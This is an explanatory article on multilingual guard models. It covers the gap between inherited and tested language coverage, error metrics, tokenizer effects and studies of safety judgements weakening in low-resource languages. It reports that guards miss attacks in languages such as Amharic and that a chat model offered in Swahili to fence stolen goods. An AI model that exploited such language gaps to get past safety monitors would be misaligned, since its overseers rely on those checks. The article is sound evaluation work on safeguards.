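# Inherited and verified language coverage in multilingual guard models

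## Guard models and what it means to cover a language

DuoGuard is a small open classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its model card (its documentation page) states that it retains "the broader language coverage inherited from the Qwen 2.5 base model". Qwen 2.5 supports 29 languages, but the developers fine-tuned DuoGuard mainly in English, French, German and Spanish, so the claim that it covers the other 25 relies on abilities inherited from the base model.

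A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's prompt, or an AI system's response, as safe or unsafe. Developers usually start with a language model, called the backbone, that has already been pretrained on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of messages with safety labels. The two stages seldom cover the same languages. A backbone's pretraining text may include dozens of languages, or more than a hundred, while safety labels are scarce outside English. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, the paper behind the guard model DuoGuard, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) pooled about two million examples of open safety data in the model's four languages, and 81.4% of the examples were in English.

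A company that runs a chatbot in Swahili therefore needs to know whether a guard with no Swahili in its fine-tuning data will catch harmful Swahili messages and allow ordinary ones.

### Where a guard sits

Most large language models in production now have guards that check both the input and the output, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). An input guard checks the user's request before the main model starts to answer, and an output guard checks the answer. Checking requests alone is not enough, because some harmful answers follow from requests that look fine. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

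Most output guards check an answer only once it is complete. A streaming guard instead scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it, so the application can cut the answer off midway. In both cases the guard only supplies a signal, and the application determines what to do with it, such as stopping the answer, replacing it with a safe one, or sending the exchange to a human reviewer.

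Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a large deployment of this kind. Classifiers run on every user request to the company's Claude Fable models. They check everything that goes into the model, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it, and in most cases a less capable Claude model can answer instead. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively for the launch of Fable 5, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

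### From backbone to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that later guards adopted. The researchers took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each response against six categories of risk, producing 13,997 labelled pairs. The researchers used three quarters of these, about 10,500, to fine-tune the backbone, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, for 500 steps on a single machine. That is very little data for a language model, but it can be enough because the backbone already learned language in pretraining, and the labelled examples mainly have to teach it where the line between safe and unsafe falls.

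Llama Guard's output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as its score. Deng and colleagues took a different route with DuoGuard and replaced the backbone's final layer, so that the model returns twelve numbers, z₁ to z₁₂, in place of words. Each number corresponds to one kind of harm, such as violent crime, hate or self-harm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each number to a probability between 0 and 1, and the score for a text x is the largest of the twelve:

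s(x) = max{σ(z₁), …, σ(z₁₂)}

The guard flags x as unsafe when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. DuoGuard's model card suggests 0.5. A streaming guard produces a score at every token, so it needs a slightly more elaborate rule. Lenin and colleagues stop the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

Whoever deploys the guard can change these thresholds without retraining it. A higher threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and a lower one does the reverse, as Google explains in its teaching material on classifiers.

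### Counting a guard's errors

Suppose a tester sends a guard 100 harmful and 100 benign messages, all in one language. The table gives invented results for that guard at two thresholds and for a useless guard that flags every message.

| Setting | Harmful flagged | Harmful missed | Benign flagged | Benign passed | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
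| Threshold 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 98 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags: at a threshold of 0.5, 80 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of benign messages that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 100. Precision starts from the flags instead and asks how many were right. The guard raised 90 flags and 80 of them were on harmful messages, so precision is 80/90, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

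F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84

People prefer a harmonic mean to a plain average because it stays close to the lower of the two values, but it still gives 0.67 to the guard that flags everything.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of harmful and benign messages, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. If the guard at threshold 0.5 receives 10,000 messages, of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of the harmful ones but also flags 990 of the 9,900 benign ones. Precision drops from 0.89 to about 0.07 and F1 to 0.14, although the guard has not changed. This mix is closer to ordinary traffic than an even split. On a test set with no benign messages, precision is always perfect and F1 does not measure false alarms.

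These measures also differ widely in published results. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, reports scores for Meta's Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. Precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.29, so nearly everything it flagged was toxic, but it missed about seven in ten toxic prompts.

Most of that problem is already present in English. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 50.0 (out of 100) on the English part of RTP-LX and 46.6 on average over all the languages in the test set. The language gap, meaning a guard's score in English minus its score in another language on the same items, is therefore small on average. A likely cause of the low scores is that the guard and the test set differ on what counts as unsafe, a mismatch that the Qwen Team found across many guards and benchmarks.

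The threshold can also change the language gap. Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team's guard model, has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On RTP-LX, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, a gap of 3.7 points. In loose mode, it scores 74.8 and 43.5 on the same prompts, a gap of 31.3 points. Evidently the model labels many more of the toxic prompts controversial in Arabic than in English. Any language gap reported for this guard therefore needs to include the mode.

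### Four senses of coverage

"The guard covers Finnish" can mean at least four things.

- *Inherited coverage*: the guard's developers attribute Finnish to it only because the backbone's pretraining included Finnish.
- *Trained coverage*: Finnish appears in the guard's own safety fine-tuning data.
- *Tested coverage*: someone has published a safety-classification score for this guard in Finnish. Any score will do, including a bad one.
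- *Verified coverage*: someone has measured both missed harm and false alarms in Finnish, on adequate data, and the results met a stated standard.

A hypothetical guard's card lists Portuguese, Finnish and Swahili, which all appear in the backbone's pretraining text. A buyer requires recall of at least 0.85 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.05 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages. The developer fine-tuned the guard on 50,000 labelled Portuguese messages and published the result in the first row of the table above, with recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The fine-tuning data contained no Finnish, but a university group later ran the full test in Finnish and found recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.03. Nobody has fine-tuned or tested the guard in Swahili.

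| Language | In the backbone's pretraining | In safety fine-tuning | Some score published | Meets the buyer's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Finnish | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Swahili | yes | no | no | unknown |

The model card lists all three languages the same way. The guard was trained and tested on Portuguese, but its coverage still falls short on both error rates and on the size of the test. The claim for Finnish was initially inherited and later proved correct, so inherited coverage is not necessarily false. The guard might work as well in Swahili as in Finnish, or it might miss nearly all harmful Swahili content.

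Each language needs its own false-alarm figure because a guard can achieve high recall by flagging the language itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier input guard from the makers of HaloGuard 2.0, warns of spurious correlations when training data treats a language or script as a form of attack and fails to balance it across safe and unsafe examples. If most of the Swahili in a fine-tuning set consists of harmful requests translated to slip past a filter, the guard may learn to flag any Swahili text. Its recall in Swahili would then be very high, but it would also flag so many safe prompts that Swahili speakers could hardly use the product.

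Existing guards differ in how much of their language coverage has been verified. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a guard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and tested it on 29,000 examples in the same 17. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists twelve supported languages and gives its multilingual results as averages for each benchmark. Its false-positive rates come from three general collections of images and text, with no breakdown by language. A buyer could not use those figures to confirm that coverage of Thai or Hindi had been verified.

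### The argument from backbone to guard

A claim of inherited coverage is shorthand for a longer argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The backbone understands the language.
2. A safety judgement learned in other languages carries over to it.
3. The test scores show this.
4. The tests resemble what speakers of the language write.

So the guard works in that language.

"Understands" in premise 1 means only that the backbone does well at ordinary tasks in the language, such as answering questions about a passage. Premise 2 requires zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which means performing a task in a language that had no examples in fine-tuning. This is harder because topic is a poor guide to harm. Lenin and colleagues point out that harmful and harmless answers about weapons, drugs or self-harm share subject matter and vocabulary, but differ in intent and in how specific and usable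 the details are. A nurse asking about overdose thresholds may use the same words as someone planning an overdose. A guard could therefore misjudge whether a Swahili message is harmful even if its backbone captures the subject correctly.

Premises 3 and 4 are about evidence. The guard must have scores in the language in question for both false alarms and missed harm, and the test messages must resemble real ones. Kumar and colleagues' test set consists of translations from English, so a good Thai score on it doesn't show how well the guard handles Thai slang.

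If someone has tested a guard on realistic messages in a language and both error rates are acceptable, a user can ignore premises 1 and 2, because it hardly matters how the guard came to judge safety in that language. Without such tests, the case for coverage depends on premise 2. Even strong evidence that the backbone reads Swahili well can't establish where the guard separates safe from unsafe messages in Swahili. The sentence on DuoGuard's card supplies only premise 1.

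The Qwen Team credit good results in languages with little fine-tuning data to a "multilingual foundation derived from the Qwen3 base model". On RTP-LX, the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode averages 83.9 over 30 such languages. This supports premise 3 for the languages as a group, but it doesn't show that each one scores well. The average would be the same if one language scored 30 and the other 29 averaged 85.8.

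## What a backbone's list of languages shows

The evidence for premise 1, that the backbone understands the language, is usually the number of languages its developers report: 29 for Qwen2.5, 100 for XLM-R, 119 for Qwen3 and about 140 for Gemma 3. As far as the developers explain them, these numbers count the languages in the pretraining text. None of the developers describes a test that a language had to pass to be counted.

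### Where the counts come from

XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook AI that the guard model CREST uses as a backbone, has the oldest and most fully documented of the four lists. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) kept 88 languages from an earlier model trained on Wikipedia in 100 languages. They replaced some of the others with more widely used ones, such as traditional Chinese and Hindi in Latin letters. They then ran language-identification software over Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to collect text in each language. Their table of languages has 100 rows, but five are romanised versions of languages that also appear in their own scripts, and Chinese and Burmese take up two rows each, which leaves 93 distinct languages. They tested XLM-R on tasks in 16 of these languages.

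Qwen2.5's count is harder to trace. On the model card for the seven-billion-parameter version, Qwen claims support for "over 29 languages" and names 13, followed by "and more". In a post on Alibaba Cloud's site, the Qwen Team wrote that the models "maintain" this support. That suggests the figure came from Qwen2, although the pretraining text grew from 7 trillion tokens to as many as 18 trillion between the two versions. Qwen's launch post gives scores for exams in Indonesian and Turkish, which are not among the 13 named languages.

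The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 "languages and dialects". It doesn't give the amount of text for any single language or a minimum for inclusion. It gives detailed results for twelve languages and tests 80 on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, and the Qwen Team left out the other 42 as "unoptimized". This leaves 39 of the 119 without a Belebele score. The report averages the Belebele results by language family, so the only score covering Georgian or Swahili is the average for a group labelled "Other".

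In its launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google says the model has "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 languages and "pretrained support" for more than 140. The smaller number presumably covers the languages that the finished chat models handle well, and the larger one those included in pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team added multilingual text, including parallel translations, and adjusted for the imbalance between languages, but it does not break the data down by language. When averoo asked where to find the 140 languages in *Languages list*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, a Google representative posted two links. A user replied that neither led to a list, and asked whether Yoruba, Shona, Burmese, Dinka and Guarani were included.

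### Unequal shares of text

XLM-R is the only one of the four whose developers published the amount of training text per language. Conneau and colleagues had 300.8 GiB (gibibytes, slightly larger than gigabytes) of English, 1.6 GiB of Swahili, and about 0.1 GiB for each of seven languages, including Oromo, Xhosa and Scottish Gaelic. They estimated that training a model of this type usually takes at least a few hundred MiB, which is several times what they had for each of those seven. The amount also varied by script, with 20.2 GiB of Hindi in its own script but only 0.5 GiB in Latin letters, which many people use when they type Hindi online.

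One of their comparisons shows that including a language in pretraining can help very little. The researchers trained single-language models on either Wikipedia or the larger web collection and tested them on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Swahili model scored 60.1% with Wikipedia text and 70.8% with web text, and the Urdu model scored 57.3% and 65.1%. The two Wikipedia models did about as well as a model that started from random weights, with no pretraining. A developer could still have listed Swahili as a pretraining language because of that Wikipedia text.

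Developers can partly correct for unequal data by showing the model small languages more often. Conneau and colleagues drew text from language i with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

where pᵢ is the language's share of all the sentences and α is a number between 0 and 1. They chose α = 0.3. If file size is a fair stand-in for the number of sentences, English has 188 times as much text as Swahili. With α = 1 the model would see 188 times as much English. With α = 0.3 it sees only 188^0.3 times as much, or about 4.8. But there is no more Swahili text than before. The model goes over the same 1.6 GiB about 39 times for every pass through the English. The adjustment also has a price, since the researchers found that lower values of α helped Swahili and Urdu at the expense of English and French.

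### Words in fragments

Before a language model processes a message, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3's tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Its vocabulary comes from joining the byte sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so common words in well-represented languages become single pieces.

The English word "water" and its Georgian equivalent, წყალი, both have five letters. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, each English letter takes one byte and each Georgian letter takes three, so "water" starts as 5 pieces and წყალი as 15. "Water" is so common in English that a tokenizer will almost certainly join its pieces into one. How many of the Georgian pieces it joins depends on how much Georgian was in the sample. If there was little, the word stays in fragments, some smaller than a letter. The model then has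 to build the meaning from fragments that have none by themselves, and it has had little Georgian text to learn from.

A larger vocabulary leaves more room for whole words in smaller languages. Conneau and colleagues raised the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the parameter count constant. Average accuracy on XNLI rose by 2.8%, so the larger vocabulary helped more than the parameters it replaced. Qwen3 has 151,669 entries. Gemma 3 has about 262,000, and its developers call its tokenizer "more balanced for non-English languages". A buyer can't tell from vocabulary size how finely a tokenizer splits Georgian, but anyone can find out by running Georgian text through it.

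### The curse of multilinguality

Languages also share the model's parameters, so each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Conneau and colleagues named this problem the "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of one fixed size on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 helped, especially in Swahili and Urdu, because what a model learns from languages with more text can improve its performance in similar languages with less. After that, accuracy declined in every language. Average accuracy on XNLI was 71.8% for the model with 7 languages and 67.7% for the one with 100.

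The researchers then widened the network's layers from 768 units to 960 for the 30-language model and to 1,152 for the 100-language model. The wider 30-language model performed as well as the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still performed worse. The researchers attributed this partly to its vocabulary, which had stayed at 150,000 entries.

Researchers were still looking for a remedy in 2024, when *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* proposed expert models. Meanwhile, developers have lengthened their lists of languages without an obvious loss. The table gives Belebele scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. Each Belebele question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25.

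| Model | Languages claimed | Indo-European | Uralic | Turkic | Dravidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 29 | 41.5 | 33.8 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 119 | 58.8 | 54.3 | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 29 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 119 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

Qwen3's list of claimed languages is four times as long, and the model does better in all four families at both sizes. The Qwen Team also doubled the amount of pretraining text and changed the training recipe, so this result doesn't refute the curse of multilinguality, but it shows that more and better data can outweigh the competition between languages.

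A backbone's size makes a larger difference than its list of languages. The Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 model on the same 119 languages, yet the 32-billion-parameter model scores 84.0 in the Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam) and the 1.7-billion one scores 43.3. Gemma 3 has a similar spread on Global MMLU-Lite, a multilingual exam, where the largest pretrained model scores 75.7 and the smallest scores 24.9, about what guessing would give. Developers often build guards on small backbones to keep them fast and cheap, so a buyer needs the score for the particular size the guard uses.

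### Languages missing from the list

A list can also omit languages that the model understands. Qwen2.5's list of 29 languages covers at most 35 of the 80 in Belebele, even if "Arabic" includes all six Arabic varieties in the test and "Chinese" includes both scripts. If the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had answered every question correctly in those 35 and guessed in the other 45, its average would have been about 58. Its actual average, weighting each language family by its number of languages, is about 81, so it must have understood a good deal in languages that its developers never claimed.

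A backbone may handle a language that its list omits because web archives contain small amounts of text in many languages nobody set out to collect, and the software that sorts text by language makes mistakes. A model that has read plenty of one language can also understand part of a close relative, the same kind of transfer that helped Swahili and Urdu in the XLM-R experiments. A guard's developer has no good reason to rule out a language only because the backbone's list omits it. Running a reading test such as Belebele in a language takes little work and gives better evidence than the list, whether or not the list includes that language.

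### What the general benchmarks measure

Even a high score in the right language and at the right model size may measure the wrong ability. Identifying a language is the easiest task. Conneau and colleagues used small, separate classifiers for it, which can label a page as Swahili without understanding the text. Answering questions about a passage is much harder, and moderating messages requires different abilities, because a guard has to recognise threats, slurs, euphemism and irony.

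A model could perfectly translate "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop," and correctly answer the question "What would be a shame?", without detecting the threat. Slurs cause a similar problem. *Inyenzi* is the Kinyarwanda word for cockroach, and Hutu extremists used it for Tutsi before and during the 1994 genocide. A model that has learned only the dictionary meaning would pass a vocabulary test but fail to detect the incitement.

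The multilingual benchmarks that these developers used mostly measure the ability to answer questions and carry out tasks:

| What the model has to do | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Understand a passage or how two sentences relate | Belebele, XQuAD, MLQA, XNLI |
| Answer exam questions | MMLU in translation, INCLUDE, IndoMMLU, TurkishMMLU |
| Solve mathematical problems | MGSM, PolyMath |
| Translate | FLoRes, WMT24++ |
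| Follow instructions | multilingual IFEval, Multi-IF |
| Know everyday facts about a culture | BLEnD |

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model recognises abuse. BLEnD, which tests cultural knowledge, probably comes closest, since slurs and euphemisms depend on local knowledge. A model's rank on multilingual exams evidently doesn't guarantee the same rank on cultural knowledge. When Qwen compared its largest Qwen2.5 chat model with five others, the Qwen model came first in instruction following and in all six knowledge exams, but third on BLEnD, behind Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini.

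The general tests are still useful for ruling out a backbone. A model that does no better than guessing on simple reading questions in Tamil is very unlikely to catch a veiled threat in Tamil. A good score removes that objection but doesn't show how well the model handles threats.

Pretraining may even leave a backbone weaker on abuse than on ordinary prose. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes filtering the text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The Qwen Team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for safety, among other qualities, to help filter and mix the data. This is sensible for a chatbot, but a guard has to recognise the words that such filters tend to remove. English has so much text that plenty of abuse probably survives filtering. A language with 0.1 GiB of text may have had hardly any abuse to begin with, and safety fine-tuning in English will not teach the model that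 language's slurs.

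## How a safety judgement can reach a language absent from fine-tuning

A safety judgement can carry over to a new language, as premise 2 requires, because a guard's verdict depends only on the message's internal representation, a long list of numbers that the backbone computes from the text. If a harmful request in Swahili and its English translation produce nearly the same numbers, the guard will treat them alike, even if its fine-tuning data contained no Swahili.

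### The score as a weighted sum

The simplest guard scores a text x with a weighted sum:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the backbone's representation of the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w·h(x), the guard multiplies each number in the representation by its weight and adds the results. Fine-tuning adjusts w, b and usually the backbone until harmful texts score high and benign ones score low.

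Several real guards end with a step of this kind. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) puts a single layer of weights on top of XLM-R. In DuoGuard, each of the twelve numbers z₁ to z₁₂ is a weighted sum. In Llama Guard, the difference between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe", taken before the model turns them into probabilities, is also a weighted sum. Such a step can work only if harmful and benign texts differ along some consistent direction in the representation. Research covered in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that toxicity has such directions.

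Now suppose that the representation of a Swahili message differs from that of its English translation by a displacement d. The Swahili score is then

w·(h(x) + d) + b = s(x) + w·d

so the score moves by w·d. The size of the displacement matters less than its direction. If a representation had only two numbers and w were (0.6, 0.8), a displacement of (−4, 3) would change the score by 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. A much smaller displacement, (−0.9, −1.2), would change it by −1.5. Two languages can therefore lie far apart in the representation and still get the same verdicts.

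Fine-tuning in English alone does not train a guard to ignore differences between languages, because the examples contain none. If the data covers several languages, a guard that scores harmful French and harmful Hindi differently makes errors in training, and fine-tuning corrects those errors. This may also help in other languages if they differ from English in similar ways.

### Shifted scores and lost separation

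Suppose that in English a guard's scores average +2 for harmful texts and −2 for benign texts. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Each average is two standard deviations from the threshold, so recall is 97.7% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. The table shows three things that could happen in another language.

| Case | Harmful average | Benign average | Recall | False-positive rate |
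|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All scores shift by −1.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% |
| All scores shift by +1.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | 99.98% | 30.9% |
| The averages move closer together | +0.5 | −0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

A downward shift causes misses and an upward shift causes false alarms. When the averages move closer together, the guard makes both errors more often.

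Changing the threshold can fully correct a uniform shift in scores, but not a loss of separation between harmful and harmless texts. If all scores are 1.5 lower than in English, moving the threshold from 0 to −1.5 restores the English error rates. If harmful texts instead average +0.5 and harmless texts −0.5, a threshold of −1.5 restores recall to 97.7% but raises the false-positive rate to 84.1%. A threshold of +1.5 lowers the false-positive rate to 2.3%, but the guard then catches only 15.9% of harmful texts.

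To choose a threshold for a language, a developer needs labelled examples of both harmful and benign messages in it. Suppose the developer has only ordinary benign traffic and finds that 30.9% of it triggers the guard. Either an upward shift or lost separation could cause this, because benign scores average −0.5 in both cases. Raising the threshold to +1.5 would fix the false alarms either way, but recall would be 97.7% if the cause was a shift and 15.9% if it was lost separation. The developer couldn't tell which without harmful examples. Testing only harmful messages is also insufficient, because recall of 69.1% could come from a downward shift or from lost separation, and lowering the threshold would repair only the shift.

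In published tests, some guards wrongly block more benign actions when the language changes, and others miss more attacks. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, translating only the user's request. With requests in Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the benign actions than in English, while the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the attacks.

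*SingGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.58 and an accuracy of 0.81 on Kumar and colleagues' 17-language test set. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. Either a downward shift or a narrower definition of harm than the test set uses would produce this pattern.

### Where translations meet inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own representation. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer where translations are most alike and built a guard on it. They ran sentences in 53 natural languages through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. They also used 20 ciphers, such as shifted alphabets. For each layer they calculated

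U = (average similarity of a sentence and its translation) − (average similarity of two unrelated sentences)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences is necessary because some layers represent all sentences in much the same way. A layer with a similarity of 0.95 for translations and 0.93 for unrelated sentences scores only 0.02. A layer with 0.70 and 0.20 scores 0.50, so it separates translations from unrelated sentences far better.

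For natural languages, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. The researchers left the chat model unchanged and trained a small neural network to classify the representations from that layer. The network has two hidden layers, so its score isn't a weighted sum, but it still relies on similar representations getting similar verdicts. Its training data came from only 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, which the researchers machine-translated into 28 other natural languages and eight ciphers.

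The choice of layer made a large difference to accuracy, which averaged 73.4% over four test sets with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer. In Ukrainian, which was absent from the training data, accuracy was 73.1% with layer 57 and 51.2% with the last layer. The researchers picked layer 57 without using any safety labels, so the result supports the idea that a safety judgement carries over better where translations lie close together. But they compared it with only three other layers, and a neighbouring layer might do just as well.

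OmniGuard's poor result with an unchanged last layer doesn't apply directly to guards such as Llama Guard and CREST. These guards also use the last layer, but their developers fine-tuned the backbone, which can bring harmful texts in different languages closer together in that layer. In practice, OmniGuard's method is limited because it requires access to the chat model's internal representations, which companies with closed models don't provide.

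OmniGuard averaged 81.9% accuracy over seven test sets translated into languages and ciphers absent from its training. Accuracy averaged 85.8% on the five sets that contain only harmful prompts, where it equals recall, and 72.1% on the two that also contain benign text. The researchers don't divide the errors on those two sets into misses and false alarms, or report the 24 unseen natural languages separately from the 12 unseen ciphers.

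### Harm and refusal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap between languages. The study tested whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produce the internal pattern that accompanies refusal in English. It used versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 with seven or eight billion parameters, which are chat models rather than guards.

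They took questions from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse, and translated them with Google Translate. Native speakers then corrected the translations. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the representation of the last token at layer 16. In English, they subtracted the average for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction, r_en. They did the same in each African language to get r_lang, and calculated how much of the English difference remained:

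retained share = (r_en·r_lang) / (r_en·r_en) × 100%

A retained share of 100% means that a language's harmful and safe texts are as far apart along the English direction as English ones are. At 0% that direction doesn't separate them, and a negative share means they lie in reverse order. Both averages in r_lang come from the same language, so any shift that affects harmful and safe texts equally cancels out.

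| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local usage gave similar results. Only Swahili in Llama kept more than a tenth of the English difference.

In the worked example, the English averages are 4 apart. If a guard's weights pointed along the refusal direction and the spread of scores stayed the same, a share of 27.3% would leave the averages 1.1 apart. This is close to the last row of the table above, where recall is 69.1% and the false positive rate is 30.9%. The next-highest share, 8.6% for Twi in Qwen2.5, would leave them 0.34 apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the guard would then catch about 57% of harmful texts and flag 43% of benign ones, which is little better than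 chance.

A real guard might do considerably better. Its developers fine-tune it to separate safe from unsafe text, often in several languages, and its weights need not follow a chat model's refusal direction. A chat model may also represent a request as harmful and still answer it, whereas a guard only has to detect the harm.

The design of the study may also exaggerate the loss. The safe texts came from different datasets than the harmful ones, and the sources varied by language. For Twi, the researchers used a collection of sentences with English translations, while for Hausa and Swahili they used a set of instructions for chatbots. The difference between the averages therefore reflects subject and format as well as harm, and there is no reason for the differences in subject and format to match those in English. The tokenizers also split Amharic into so many fragments that its measurements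 are probably distorted, as the researchers acknowledge.

In a part of the study that applies more directly to guards, the researchers trained a simple classifier on English representations, using a weighted sum like the one above. It separated safe from harmful English prompts almost perfectly, but it often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. A near-perfect score in English evidently doesn't guarantee that the same weights work in other languages. In Mistral, the classifier gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities, even though the retained share was negative. Without its results on safe Swahili prompts, there is no way to tell whether it recognised harm or would have flagged most Swahili text.

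Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but fail to connect them with refusal. They cite Mistral's offer, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. But they also note that the model failed to understand one wording of that request and only partly understood the other. The problem would then lie in premise 1, the backbone's grasp of Swahili, which better safety training in English would be unlikely to fix.

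Other studies of chat models also point to lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the refusal directions of 14 languages were roughly parallel, but that models often separated the two kinds of prompt poorly outside English. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, translated the same prompts into every language and measured separation on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (they are cleanly apart). The scores were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

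### Related languages and backbone data

If the judgement carries over through shared representations, it should carry over best between languages that the backbone represents in similar ways. Bansal and Mishra tested this with CREST. They translated a set of harmful prompts into XLM-R's 100 languages, averaged the representations for each language, and clustered the languages into eight groups. One group contained mostly Indian languages, including Hindi, and another mostly East and Southeast Asian languages, including Chinese.

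They then fine-tuned one guard on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, and tested each guard in six languages from each group. The table gives F1 averaged over six machine-translated test sets.

| Fine-tuning language | Indian group | East and Southeast Asian group |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Each guard outperformed the other in its own language group, the Hindi guard by 3.6 points and the Chinese guard by only 0.8. Similarity between languages therefore helps predict transfer, but how much it helps depends on the language.

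The gain from combining the two languages is harder to interpret. Compared with the better of the two single-language guards in each group, the combined guard scored lower on Aegis and JBB-Behaviors, which both include benign messages. It scored higher on the other four test sets, at least three of which contain only harmful prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from the combined guard giving generally higher harm scores, which raises F1 on a harmful-only set even if the guard is no better at separating harmful from benign messages.

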